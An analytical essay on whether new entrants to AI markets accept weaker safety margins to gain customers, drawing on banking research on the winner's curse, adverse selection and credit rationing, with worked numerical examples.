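# Whether firms entering AI markets accept weaker safety margins to win customers

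## The question, and what would count as evidence

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) decide before each release how much risk to accept. They choose how long to test a system, which requests it should refuse, who may use it and how closely to monitor its use after release. People who work on AI policy often worry that newcomers make these choices less carefully than established companies. A firm that arrives late has few customers, little reputation and less information than its rivals, and caution slows it down and loses it sales. Economists have had longer to test the same worry about new lenders, airlines and other entrants to older markets.

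The claim has two parts: firms entering a market choose weaker safety margins than established firms do, and they do so to win customers. The difference can exist without the motive, since a newcomer may take less care simply because it does not know how to take more. The claim is also narrower than the familiar one that competition makes every firm less careful. If competition lowered all margins equally, newcomers and established firms would look alike. Even the familiar claim needs evidence case by case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, lists liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems among the things that can alter the outcome.

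The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) comes close to an official statement of the broad argument about competition. It reviews research on general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) for the governments that started the series after a summit in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write independently of those governments, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Their chapter on risk management describes a market failure, where what is profitable for a company differs from what would be best for society. Companies have little financial reason to prevent many of the harms from AI, because these fall on third parties or are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A developer that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to "less-cautious competitors". The argument is worded conditionally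 throughout and does not identify the less cautious competitors as newcomers. According to the chapter, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is "limited evidence on their long ...".

### Safety margins and entrants

A safety margin is the distance a firm keeps between the risk it accepts when it deploys a product and the point at which it should expect serious harm. An engineer can calculate the margin of a bridge by comparing the load it will carry with the load that would break it. AI developers have no such figure. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, and that firms often set their tolerance for risk implicitly, through policy and habit. An outsider therefore has to infer the margin from precautions. Financial reserves against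 damage claims are one, and four others matter more in AI:

- Length of testing. A developer that spends six weeks looking for dangerous abilities, where a rival spends one, has a better chance of finding them before its users do.
- Strictness of refusals. Developers train models to decline requests such as instructions for a weapon. A stricter setting stops more harmful answers and also turns away more harmless questions.
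- Limits on access. A developer can open a model to everyone, to businesses whose identity it has checked, or to a handful of testers.
- Monitoring after release. A developer can watch for signs of misuse and close the accounts responsible.

Each of these precautions has a drawback that a customer might notice, such as a later launch, an unhelpful answer, a form to fill in or a loss of privacy, which makes the claim plausible. The same precautions leave different safety margins on different products. A week of testing may be ample for a model that writes product descriptions but dangerously short for one that can break into computer networks, so a firm with fewer safeguards does not necessarily have the weaker margin.

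An entrant is a firm new to a market or segment, whether a start-up or a large company arriving from another business. A phone maker that releases its first language model is an entrant, and so is a leading chatbot company when it starts selling medical advice. An established developer is an AI company that already holds a substantial share of the market in question. Large entrants deserve attention because they lack customers in the new market but have plenty of money, lawyers and reputation from the old one, so if they also accept thin safety margins, a shortage of money is not the reason.

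Firms can enter at several points in the AI supply chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the chain as running from the developer, which trains the model, to the deployer, a business that adapts it for a particular use, and then to the user. At the far end stands the recipient, who experiences the result without having had any part in producing it. The chain can be shorter, since users can also reach a model directly from its developer, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out. (The European Union's AI Act has different names for these roles: its "provider" is the developer here, and its "deployer" is the user.)

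Each party in this chain has only part of the information. Developers know their models' failings but not how others will use the models. Deployers, which Reed and colleagues describe as often smaller and less technically capable, customise the model for the settings where harm occurs. Users know their own purposes but may not know about the failings found upstream. A start-up entering the market with a legal chatbot built on an established developer's model therefore relies partly on that developer's safeguards, and its safety margin depends on both firms' decisions.

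### Who brings the risk and who bears it

Some risks come from customers. A borrower may not repay a loan, and a user may want an AI model's help writing malicious software. Other risks fall on customers, who may buy a faulty product, or on third parties who neither bought the product nor used it.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes two incidents from November 2024 that show the difference between the last two. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, which harmed the person using the product. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%, which harmed the outlets, although other people were using the product. The researchers matched 1,901 such incidents to the filings in which companies must tell US investors about material risks. The filings covered the relevant type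 of risk for 67% of system failures, meaning errors, malfunctions and attacks on the system, but for 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Since companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, the gap is a rough guide to which harms they expect to pay for. It doesn't measure how carefully they behave, and it leaves out the many start-ups that do not file with the US regulator.

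Economists have three terms for the problems involved. Adverse selection is the tendency of an offer to attract riskier customers or sellers when the other side cannot tell them apart from safer ones. If a health insurer charges everyone the same price, people who expect to fall ill have the most reason to buy. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk once somebody else bears part of the cost, as when a driver with full theft insurance stops locking the car. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. Bengio and colleagues give the example of intimate images made with AI without the consent of the person shown, who suffers psychological and social harm that the product's price does not reflect.

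These distinctions matter because whether a weaker safety margin wins customers depends on the kind of risk. Customers have a reason to avoid a product that may injure them, if they can see the danger. They have much less reason to avoid one that injures strangers, and a customer who intends harm will prefer the weaker margin. An entrant that relaxes its precautions could therefore gain malicious users, lose careful ones and leave the rest indifferent.

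### Four explanations of a weaker margin

Suppose that an entrant does have a weaker margin than the established developers. It may have chosen that margin for growth, as the claim holds. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, come closest to putting this into mathematics. In their model an established firm and an entrant each decide what share of their training data to label for performance and what share for safety. Each then maximises performance while keeping its safety violations below a limit, written τ (tau), beyond which its reputation would suffer. The entrant's limit is the looser one:

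τ(entrant) > τ(established firm)

The established firm has to train partly for safety, which lowers its performance in a way that more data cannot fully offset. The entrant can therefore match it with finite data even if the established firm has infinite data. When both have finite data, the amount the entrant needs grows at first in step with its rival's dataset, then more slowly, and finally not at all. The closer the two firms' safety limits are, the more data the entrant needs. A weaker safety margin therefore helps the entrant compete in this model, but the weaker margin is an assumption. Jagadeesan and colleagues justify it on the grounds that small firms face less public scrutiny and that some rules apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing power.

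Tsoy (2026) reaches a contrary result in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. The paper considers several competing businesses that deploy one developer's AI model and lose money when accidents happen. A business that invests in safety lowers its own costs and can take sales from its rivals, so competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The developer, however, may invest too little because it does not collect the full value of the improvement.

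The two models reach different conclusions mainly because they rest on different assumptions about safety. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, safety reduces performance, whereas in Tsoy's, firms can buy more safety without making the product less useful. The growth explanation is therefore more convincing for precautions that customers find annoying, such as strict refusals, than for those that make a product work better. Tsoy's firms also start out identical, so none is a newcomer, and his analysis covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes.

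A firm that lacks skill or money could end up with a weak safety margin without choosing one. A company of twenty people may have nobody who knows how to test whether a model can assist with a biological weapon, and it may be unable to afford outside testers. Such a firm might gladly adopt its rivals' precautions if someone provided them.

Differences in law are another possible explanation. Firms that sell similar products can have different duties because of their size, country or place in the supply chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the EU's AI Act divides obligations among model providers, system providers and deployers. A business that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The legal and growth explanations overlap when a firm moves to another country to avoid stricter rules, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage.

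Finally, the entrant may release its product in a different form, such as an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) anyone can download. The developer cannot control later use, so it gives up most access limits and monitoring however seriously it takes safety. Bengio and colleagues note that misuse becomes harder to prevent and trace once others can copy and modify a model outside controlled settings. But a newcomer may publish its weights because free models attract users, and in that case it has chosen a form of release that weakens its safety margin in order to grow.

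### What would tell them apart

Three kinds of evidence can help distinguish these explanations: how entrants' safety margins compare with those of established firms at equal capability, how the margins change over time, and how customers respond. Each explanation implies a different pattern.

| Source of the weaker margin | Compared with established firms at equal capability | Over time | Customers' response |
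|---|---|---|---|
| Choice for growth | Weaker even where the entrant has ample money and faces the same rules | Tightens once the firm has customers to lose; loosens if it falls behind | Some move to the looser or faster product |
| Lack of skill or money | Weaker among small entrants, similar among rich ones | Tightens with hiring and funding | None needed |
| Different law | Weaker only where the rules differ | Shifts when a rule takes effect or begins to cover the firm | None needed |
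| Open weights | Weaker in access limits and monitoring, not necessarily in testing | Tightens if the firm moves later models to its own servers | Some come for low cost and control, whatever the safeguards |

Equal capability is the hardest condition to meet. An entrant's first model often trails the leaders, so the fair comparison is with the precautions an established developer took when its own model had reached the same level. Even then, the answer depends on how risk is measured. According to Bengio and colleagues, some companies describe their risk tolerance in terms of marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to the danger from existing models and other technologies. By that measure, an entrant whose model matches a rival's from a year earlier adds little risk and can defend lighter precautions than the rival took, though the same precautions would look weak if risk were measured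 by the harm the model itself could do if misused.

Changes in a firm's safety margins over time help identify their cause only if the possible causes change at different times. In a successful start-up, customers, money, staff and public attention usually grow together, so a safety margin that tightens in those years is consistent with nearly every row of the table. Large entrants are more useful cases because they have money before they have customers. Dates on which a law changes while a firm's market position stays the same are also useful.

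A firm may relax its precautions because it mistakenly believes customers want it to. Evidence of its intentions, such as internal messages or employee testimony, would support the claim about motive. Only data on what customers buy, or on how they react when a product becomes stricter, could show whether the strategy works.

Laboratory experiments can avoid some of these difficulties because the experimenter can give everyone the same abilities and rules. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants in a race of uncertain length. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which advanced one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and earned more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback on winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%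 depending on the group. The preregistered hypotheses were not supported. Players behaved no differently at 60% than at 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose it more often, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 against p = 0.113). This is suggestive evidence about people who trail in a race, but the players had no customers, and a firm new to a market is not always behind in technology.

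Counts of real accidents are likely to make entrants look safer than they are. A product with more users has more occasions to fail, and Jagadeesan and colleagues expect the public to uncover more violations at large companies because people send their models so many more queries. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves report fewer than 2% of incidents, so the record depends heavily on journalists and other outsiders. A little-known developer could operate with a thin safety margin for years without appearing in it. For now, most comparisons between developers have to rely on the precautions they take. Bengio and colleagues caution that evidence on how well such precautions work in practice "remains limited", partly because so few incidents are systematically recorded.

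## Why an entrant attracts the riskier customers

Two firms can take identical precautions and still carry different amounts of risk, because they serve different people. Economists worked this out for banks. When a new bank opens in a town, older banks have been turning people away for years, and many of those people still want a loan. Beyhaghi, Fracassi and Weitzner, in *Adverse Selection in Corporate Loan Markets*, repeat what the finance chief of one new bank told the economist Sherrill Shaffer, that as soon as you open, "every deadbeat in town lines up to try to borrow from you". If other entrants have the same experience, some of them will have thin safety margins even though they haven't lowered their standards.

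### How rejected applicants find a new bank

Broecker (1990), in *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition*, supplied the basic model. Each bank tests its applicants, but the tests are imperfect, and one bank's errors are independent of another's. A risky applicant who fails one bank's test may therefore pass another's. As the number of banks grows, more applicants pass at least one test, and the average borrower becomes riskier.

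This is a form of the winner's curse, the loss that comes from winning a customer whom better-informed rivals turned down. The name comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an oil field's value tends to buy it. In lending, a bank can suffer this loss simply because its rivals have already run a test whose result it cannot see, even if they are no more skilled at judging borrowers.

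Shaffer (1997) applied the idea to new banks in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, a working paper that became a journal article the next year. Suppose that 800 good risks and 200 bad ones want loans, and that every bank's test is right 80% of the time about both kinds. To make the effect plain, suppose also that each later bank sees only the people whom the earlier ones rejected.

| Bank | Good applicants | Bad applicants | Good approved | Bad approved | Bad share of its loans |
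|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 800 | 200 | 640 | 40 | 5.9% |
| Entrant | 160 | 160 | 128 | 32 | 20% |
| Third bank | 32 | 128 | about 26 | about 26 | 50% |

The entrant applies the same test as strictly as the first bank, yet more than three times as large a share of its loans goes to bad risks. Each round of screening takes most of the good applicants out of the pool but few of the bad ones, so the ratio of good to bad among those left falls to a quarter of what it was. To lower its share of loans to bad risks to the first bank's 5.9%, the entrant would need a much more accurate test than its rival's, one that is right about 94% of the time.

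A real entrant also sees people who have never applied anywhere. If 500 of them, in the usual proportions, joined the 320 rejects, 10.4% of the entrant's loans would go to bad risks. Established banks see some of one another's rejects too, but in Shaffer's account the new bank also faces a backlog of people whom every existing bank rejected over some past period. The size of the backlog depends on how long people keep trying. Applications take time and money, and a farmer who needed a loan for spring planting has no use for one in August, so many people eventually give up.

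For a market of n equally accurate banks, Shaffer derives the share of their lending that the banks should expect to lose. Let g be the proportion of applicants who are good risks, p the probability that a test passes a good applicant, and q the probability that it rejects a bad one. Good borrowers fail to repay a fraction L(good) of what they borrow, and bad borrowers a larger fraction L(bad). Then:

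loss rate = [ g × L(good) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) + (1 − g) × L(bad) × (1 − qⁿ) ] ÷ [ g × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) + (1 − g) × (1 − qⁿ) ]

The term 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that a good applicant passes at least one of the n tests, and 1 − qⁿ is the same chance for a bad applicant. The denominator therefore counts everyone who gets a loan, and the numerator weights each group by the share it fails to repay. Most good applicants get a loan at the first or second attempt, so additional banks mainly let in bad ones and the loss rate rises with n. If good borrowers in the example repay everything and bad ones repay half, the loss rate is 2.9% with one bank and 4.3% with two, and it approaches 10% as the number of banks grows. These rates are averages over banks that share a market evenly, and a newcomer facing the backlog does worse than the average.

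Higher losses do not necessarily reduce profits or leave society worse off. The entrant in the table also lends to 128 good applicants whom the first bank wrongly refused, and Shaffer shows that the banks' combined profits can rise as the number of banks grows if good loans are common and profitable enough.

### Entrants that foresee the problem

The bank in the example accepts every applicant who passes its test. *Adverse Selection as a Barrier to Entry in the Banking Industry* (Dell'Ariccia, Friedman and Marquez, 1999) instead considers a potential entrant that expects to attract riskier borrowers. In the paper's model, banks learn about borrowers by lending to them and can drop those who turn out to be bad risks when their loans come up for renewal. An outside bank cannot tell these rejected borrowers from those who are new to the market.

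If the outsider offers a low interest rate, it will attract customers, including everyone the existing banks have dropped. If it charges enough to cover the resulting losses, the existing banks can undercut it, because each can at least recognise the borrowers it dropped itself. With two banks already competing on price, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues find no equilibrium in which a third one enters, so the mechanism that makes entry risky in Shaffer's model prevents it altogether in theirs.

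When banks enter new markets, they seem to choose ones they know more about. *Entry in Banking Markets*, which uses data on US bank branches from 1981 to 2016, reports that banks were more likely to expand into counties whose mix of industries resembled that of the counties they already served.

An entrant can also change how it screens. *Bad Loans and Entry in Local Credit Markets* (Bofondi and Gobbi, 2003) summarises two models of this. In Gehrig's, an entrant with a poor pool of applicants tests them less accurately and charges higher interest instead. In Riordan's, banks respond to additional competitors by demanding a better test result before they lend, although defaults may rise anyway. Gehrig's model matters more for the claim about entrants, because in it the poor pool makes weaker screening a sensible business decision, so a firm can end up with both riskier customers and weaker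 screening.

### Shared tests

This depends on banks making different mistakes. If all banks use the same screening test, called a common filter, an applicant who fails at one bank fails at every other, so a new bank has no reason to fear the backlog of rejected applicants. Credit bureaus and commercial credit scores come close to being a common filter for consumer loans in the United States.

Shaffer illustrates the effect with 20 banks, each using a separate test that is 90% accurate. A bad applicant who tries all 20 has only a 12% chance of being rejected every time, so 88% of bad risks eventually get a loan. A single test shared by all the banks would produce the same loss rate if it were right just 53.2% of the time.

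However, this comparison overstates the common filter's advantage because it counts only losses. A test of that quality would also reject 46.8% of good applicants, nearly all of whom would get a loan somewhere under the separate tests. Shaffer therefore repeats the calculation for profits, assuming 10% interest and full repayment by good borrowers. If 80% of applicants are good and bad ones repay half their loans, a common filter needs to be only 53.5% accurate to be as profitable as the separate tests. If 90% are good and bad ones repay 80% of their loans, it needs to be 89.7% accurate. Sharing a test is most useful when there are many bad customers and each causes large losses.

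Banks can also use the same credit score but set different pass marks. Shaffer expects borrowers to learn which bank is the least demanding, and the riskiest to go there. An entrant with the lowest pass mark would then have the riskiest customers because of the standard it chose.

### What lenders' records show

Shaffer tested the prediction using about 475,000 quarterly records from all US commercial banks between 1986 and 1995. He compared the share of loans that banks of different ages wrote off, after subtracting money they later recovered. Banks in their first year wrote off 60% less than the average, presumably because new loans take time to go bad. From the third year to the sixth they wrote off between 81% and 102% more than the average, and from the seventh to the ninth between 37% and 56% more. The difference stopped being statistically significant only in the tenth year.

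Inexperience is one possible explanation, but Shaffer doubts it because US regulators charter only banks with experienced people in key positions. It is harder to rule out that new banks in a hurry to grow approved people whom an older bank with the same information would have refused, because write-offs look the same either way. Age is also a poor predictor of an individual bank's write-offs, since Shaffer's whole statistical model accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in them.

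His second test used nearly 3,000 older banks, each operating in a single metropolitan area in 1990. Write-offs were higher in areas with more banks, and an increase from five banks to six was associated with a rise of 2.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The effect appeared in commercial loans but not in consumer loans, for which banks could consult the same credit bureaus. This is consistent with common filters working, though Shaffer notes other possible reasons, such as credit card markets extending well beyond one city.

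Italy is a better test, because the entrants were existing banks moving into new provinces. The authorities eased limits on branches and on distant lending in the 1980s and removed the branch limits entirely in March 1990. A severe recession in 1992 and 1993 then exposed the weak loans. Bofondi and Gobbi studied 7,275 combinations of bank and province, covering 729 banks and 95 provinces, and measured the share of business loans that went bad each year from 1993 to 1996. They allowed for fixed differences between banks and between provinces, so a bank's general willingness to take risks cannot explain the results. An entrant's loans had a predicted default rate of 10.05%, against 3.38% for an established lender with a large share of the province's market and 4.08% for one with a small share.

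Separating lenders with a local branch from those without one changes the picture considerably:

| Lender in a province | Predicted default rate |
|---|---|
| Established, with a branch and a large market share | 2.35% |
| Entrant that opened a branch | about 3.15% |
| Established, without a branch, relatively large market share | 5.04% |
| Entrant without a branch | 10.03% |

Entrants that opened a branch did only slightly worse than the strongest established lenders, but in 452 of 493 cases the bank already had borrowers in the province. Entrants without a branch probably had a worse pool of applicants and were also worse at screening them, since they knew less about local firms. They did better in provinces where many borrowers were new to the banks, which fits the theory, because newcomers make the backlog a smaller share of applicants. In the published version, *Informational Barriers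 to Entry into Credit Markets*, Bofondi and Gobbi (2006) argue that such disadvantages help explain why entry stayed slow after deregulation, much as Dell'Ariccia and colleagues would predict. But a bank might also relax its standards only in the provinces it is trying to enter, and default rates alone cannot rule that out.

Beyhaghi and colleagues used banks' private estimates of each borrower's chance of default. Large US banks report these estimates to the Federal Reserve, and earlier researchers did not have access to them. The sample contains 21,924 new corporate loans that 23 banking groups made between late 2014 and the end of 2019. Each additional bank in a county was associated with a 1.1 basis point higher estimated chance of default, against an average of 134 basis points. Six more banks would therefore raise the average borrower's risk modestly, by about 5%.

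Counties with many banks differ from others in many ways, so Beyhaghi and colleagues also looked at a change that had nothing to do with borrowers. In 2016 the largest banks became subject to extra capital requirements and cut back their lending. A firm that failed to get a loan from one of them was then less likely to be a bad risk, so other lenders had less reason to be wary of it. Interest rates and estimated default risk fell in the counties where those banks had been most active, as the theory predicts. The study concerns the number of banks, though, and does not compare new banks with old ones. Darmouni's *Informational Frictions and the Credit Crunch* (2020) also finds that companies looking for a new lender are worse risks than average, but the effect was too small to explain the collapse of large corporate lending in the 2007–2009 crisis.

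Online consumer lenders are closer to the technology start-ups that worry people in AI. *Fintech Borrowers* (Di Maggio and Yao, 2020) examined 3.79 million personal loans from 2012 to 2017, using records from a US credit bureau. It defines fintech lenders as recently founded firms that operate only online and take no deposits. Among borrowers with similar credit records in the same postcode and month, those with a fintech loan were 1.1 percentage points more likely to fall behind on repayments within 15 months. That is a large gap, since the average for all loans was 1.4%. The average credit score of fintech borrowers rose from 668 to 703 as lenders spent more years in a state, which looks as if newcomers start with borrowers other lenders don't want and attract safer ones later.

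That reading needs some qualification, because traditional lenders' borrowers also had better credit scores the longer the lender had been in a state (631 rising to 679), and their scores were lower than fintech borrowers' throughout. Part of the difference in defaults arose after the loan, when fintech borrowers took on more new debt than comparable bank customers did. Di Maggio and Yao also found that fintech lenders relied heavily on credit reports. Credit score, loan size and the date explained 44% of the variation in fintech lenders' interest rates, but only 2% at traditional lenders. A lender that looks at little beyond credit reports will miss weaknesses that a loan officer might notice.

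The fintech lenders did not necessarily lose money, either. They charged interest rates about 1.5 percentage points higher on average, and their rates predicted default better than traditional lenders' rates did. Di Maggio and Yao leave open whether these firms sought riskier borrowers to establish themselves in the market or simply received the people nobody else would serve, which is the most important distinction for the claim about entrants.

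In US mortgage lending, however, fintech lenders had fewer problems with their loans than banks did, even though their borrowers had lower credit scores, according to *Fintech lenders and borrowers screening*, which covers conforming mortgages from 2012 to 2022. One possible reason is that conforming mortgages must meet market-wide standards, which makes it harder for a risky borrower rejected by one lender to be accepted by another. The result also shows that an entrant that screens customers better can accept those whom others consider too risky and still end up safer.

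### Refused users of AI

The same thing could happen in AI if people whom one developer turns away take their requests to another. The equivalent of the credit test is everything a developer uses to separate harmful users from harmless ones: refusals trained into the model, automatic filters on questions and answers, identity checks, and investigations that end in a ban. The rejected applicants are people who have received a refusal or lost an account, and a new developer's backlog is everyone older developers have rejected in these ways who has not given up.

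Refused chatbot users are less likely to give up than rejected borrowers, because opening an account with another chatbot can take minutes. The attrition that limits the backlog in Shaffer's banking model should therefore be weaker. A user can also reword a request and try the same chatbot again, whereas borrowers in Shaffer's model cannot reapply to the same bank. Making twenty attempts with one chatbot is a little like applying to twenty banks, at least until the developer notices the pattern and closes the account. A user who succeeds this way has no need to switch to another chatbot.

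Malicious users are presumably much rarer than bad borrowers, so even an accurate test can reject mostly harmless people. Suppose 10 of 10,000 users are malicious and the first developer's test is right 99% of the time. The developer rejects about 100 harmless users and nearly all of the malicious ones. If only these rejected users applied to an entrant, 9% of its applicants would be malicious, compared with 0.1% of the first developer's, but ten out of eleven would still be harmless. An entrant that advertises fewer refusals could truthfully say that it mostly serves people its rivals had treated unfairly, while also attracting most of the malicious users in the market.

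AI developers could create common filters by sharing lists of banned accounts or descriptions of known attacks. Those that build on the same model already share a filter in effect, so a person whom that model has refused elsewhere gains less by trying a start-up that uses it. An entrant that trains its own model has no such protection. The drawback of shared safeguards is that a prompt that defeats them may work on every product that relies on them. Judging by Shaffer's profit calculations, sharing would be most valuable against misuse in which a single success does great damage, such as help with a weapon. His point about pass marks also applies, since developers could use the same filter at different settings and determined users would look for the loosest.

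The lending studies support only by analogy the idea that refused users move to newer developers. Direct evidence would have to link a refusal or ban at one developer to the same person's later activity at another, but each developer sees only the activity on its own service. Researchers could also check whether abusive requests increase at smaller developers after a large one tightens its rules, much as Beyhaghi and colleagues used the change in capital requirements. They would have to separate malicious users from ordinary customers who left because the new refusals annoyed them.

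Risky customers may move to AI entrants less than the banking model implies. A borrower can use any bank's money equally well, but a weak model is less useful to an attacker than a strong one, so an entrant whose model trails the leaders will attract few of the people whose plans require the best. Open-weight models also draw away some users whom other companies have refused, since people who can run a capable model on their own computers have little reason to open an account with a new company that might monitor them. The most exposed entrants offer a highly capable model on their own servers, with filters no better than their rivals'.

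The analogy is weakest on who bears the loss. A bank that lends to a bad risk loses its own money, which gives it a reason to improve its test, raise its rates or stay out of the market. Loan losses at Shaffer's new banks had come close to those at older banks by their tenth year. The loss from AI misuse often falls on third parties, so unless liability law shifts it back to the developer, dangerous customers give the developer little reason to stay out of the market or tighten its safeguards later. A bank can see a missed loan payment in its accounts, but a developer may not even know that it has dangerous customers, since the victim of a fraudulent email may never find out which model wrote it.

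## Credit rationing and the customers left unserved

When a bank has more loan applicants than money to lend, it often turns some of them away instead of raising its interest rate until enough of them give up. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, explained why this can be more profitable. Their explanation implies that some applicants who are turned away are good customers, whom a new lender could serve without lowering its standards.

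### Why a lender refuses instead of charging more

Suppose every loan is for 100. Eighty percent of borrowers have a safe project that is certain to pay 120. The other 20% have a risky project that pays 210 half the time and nothing otherwise. The lender cannot tell the two kinds of borrower apart, and a borrower whose project fails repays nothing.

At 20% interest everyone owes 120, which safe borrowers can just afford. The lender expects to collect:

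0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × ½ × 120 = 108

Above 20%, safe borrowers would lose money on their projects, so they stop applying.

| Interest rate | Who applies | Expected repayment per loan of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone | 99 |
| 20% | Everyone | 108 |
| 21% | Risky borrowers only | 60.5 |
| 100% | Risky borrowers only | 100 |
| 110% | Risky borrowers only | 105 |

No risky borrower can pay more than 110%, so the lender can expect at most 105 once the safe borrowers have left. It therefore keeps its rate at 20% even when demand is unmet. If 1,000 people apply and it has money for 700 loans, it turns 300 away. It would also refuse anyone who offered to pay 25%, because only a borrower with a risky project would make that offer.

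In credit rationing, a lender refuses some applicants whatever interest rate they offer, because a higher rate would worsen the pool of borrowers. Stiglitz and Weiss add that a higher rate can change what borrowers do with the money. Someone whose project fails repays nothing whatever the rate, so an increase costs more to a borrower with a dependable project than to one with a risky project. A higher rate therefore gives a borrower who could choose either project more reason to gamble.

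The lender could instead demand more collateral, property it may seize if the borrower doesn't repay. This raises what it can recover from any given borrower but may also change who applies. Wealthy people can pledge the most, and Stiglitz and Weiss expect them to be more willing to take risks, partly because some became wealthy by taking risks that paid off. Their argument is theoretical, however, and *Collateral and Asymmetric Information in Lending Markets* provides evidence that collateral reduces both adverse selection and moral hazard.

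### Refused after screening, or left out

In the example, the bank turned away 300 people because it ran out of money, without learning anything about them. On average 240 of them have safe projects and 60 have risky ones, the same proportions as among the people who got loans. An entrant that lends to them at 20% can expect 108 per loan, just as the first bank does.

The result is very different if the first bank screened its applicants. In Shaffer's example, it rejected 160 safe borrowers and 160 risky ones. An entrant that lent to all of them at 20% would collect an average of only 90 on each loan of 100. To get its money back at that rate, it would need at least two thirds of its borrowers to be safe. The entrant faces a winner's curse only when the people without loans have already been screened and rejected.

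Stiglitz and Weiss also show that as the supply of funds grows, fewer applicants are denied loans, and the interest rate stays the same until rationing ends. An entrant that brings new money into a rationed market can therefore grow without accepting a worse class of borrower or undercutting other lenders.

But the entrant has to offer the same terms. Stiglitz and Weiss's model assumes that safe and risky projects have the same average return, but the example here, like Neri's in *Equilibrium Credit Rationing*, gives the safe project a higher one. If the risky project paid 240 instead of 210, the averages would be equal, and some lenders could profitably specialise in applicants whom others had turned away. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants and enough money for 900 loans. The market could settle with 875 loans at 20% interest and 25 at 116%, since both kinds of loan would bring in 108 on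 average. All 25 loans at 116% would go to risky borrowers, and 100 safe applicants would get nothing. So an entrant can start with an average group of unserved customers and end up with only the risky ones because of the price it charges.

The entrant also has to know which group it is facing. Stiglitz and Weiss describe rationed applicants as "observationally indistinguishable" from those who receive loans, and an applicant rejected for good reason can claim that the bank ran out of money. The entrant may learn more from the other bank's finances. If that bank is short of funds, it has probably been turning away good customers as well as bad.

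Darmouni tested this idea on large US corporate loans around the 2007–2009 crisis. Among companies that had lost their previous lender, those whose lender was more exposed to the crisis found a new one more easily. An increase of one standard deviation in the old lender's exposure raised the chance of finding a new lender by 20%. However, new lenders seem to have relied almost entirely on information about the companies that every lender could see, so they had little need to infer anything from the broken relationship. The borrowers were mostly large and relatively transparent, and a small firm would have found it harder to show that its bank's troubles were to blame.

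Some people go without loans because they belong to a group that no bank serves. Stiglitz and Weiss point out that lending to such a group may be unprofitable, even when its members have valuable projects, because banks struggle to filter out the risky ones. An entrant that understands the group better could serve it safely, but one that lends to everyone in it would fund the risky projects the older banks were avoiding.

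The unserved pool can also deteriorate over time. *A Dynamic Theory of Lending Standards* (Fishman, Parker and Straub, 2020) models borrowers who can apply to another bank later if one rejects them. When banks investigate applicants closely, good borrowers get funded and leave while bad ones stay, which gives every bank more reason to investigate the next applicant. The pool does not deteriorate when banks approve people without a close look, because both kinds of borrower leave. An entrant therefore does best to arrive when its rivals are lenient, though that is also when the fewest customers are unserved.

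A newcomer can even attract the best borrowers. *Lending to Uncreditworthy Borrowers* (Sengupta, 2007) models a newcomer facing a rival that knows every borrower's quality. The newcomer offers a low interest rate but demands a lot of collateral, which appeals to borrowers who are confident of repaying. The rival keeps the middling borrowers, so the newcomer doesn't have to design an offer that suits them too. But Sengupta also finds that as a lender's costs fall, accepting good and bad borrowers together becomes more profitable than sorting them, so a newcomer with plenty of cheap funding may screen less because it can afford the losses.

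### When many new borrowers arrive

Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2006), in *Lending Booms and Lending Standards*, explain why banks may stop sorting borrowers when a market is growing quickly. Collateral helps banks sort because people who expect to fail are reluctant to pledge their property. But good borrowers find collateral a nuisance, so a bank that stops asking for it can win them from its rivals, at the risk of also attracting applicants those rivals have rejected.

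The size of that danger depends on how many applicants are new to every bank. In the running example, half of the 320 applicants rejected by the first bank are safe and half are risky, so a lender would lose money by giving them all unsecured loans at 20%. If 400 first-time borrowers in the usual proportions join them, 480 of the 720 people in the pool are safe, and the lender breaks even. With any more newcomers, unsecured lending becomes profitable. Collateral requirements then fall because the rejected applicants are a smaller share of the pool, even though their number hasn't changed.

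Dell'Ariccia and Marquez find that lending without collateral leaves banks with worse loans and lower profits and makes a financial crisis more likely. It also increases the combined gains of banks and borrowers, since more good projects get funded and nobody bears the cost of pledging collateral. In their model, the arrival of new customers triggers the change, and established banks loosen their standards too. Someone who saw an entrant lending without collateral during a boom might therefore wrongly conclude that entry was the cause.

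The US market for subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit records) offers some evidence. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) covers more than 50 million mortgage applications in 387 metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2006. Subprime lenders rejected a smaller share of applicants in areas where applications grew faster. A one standard deviation rise in applications was associated with a 4 percentage point fall in their rejection rate.

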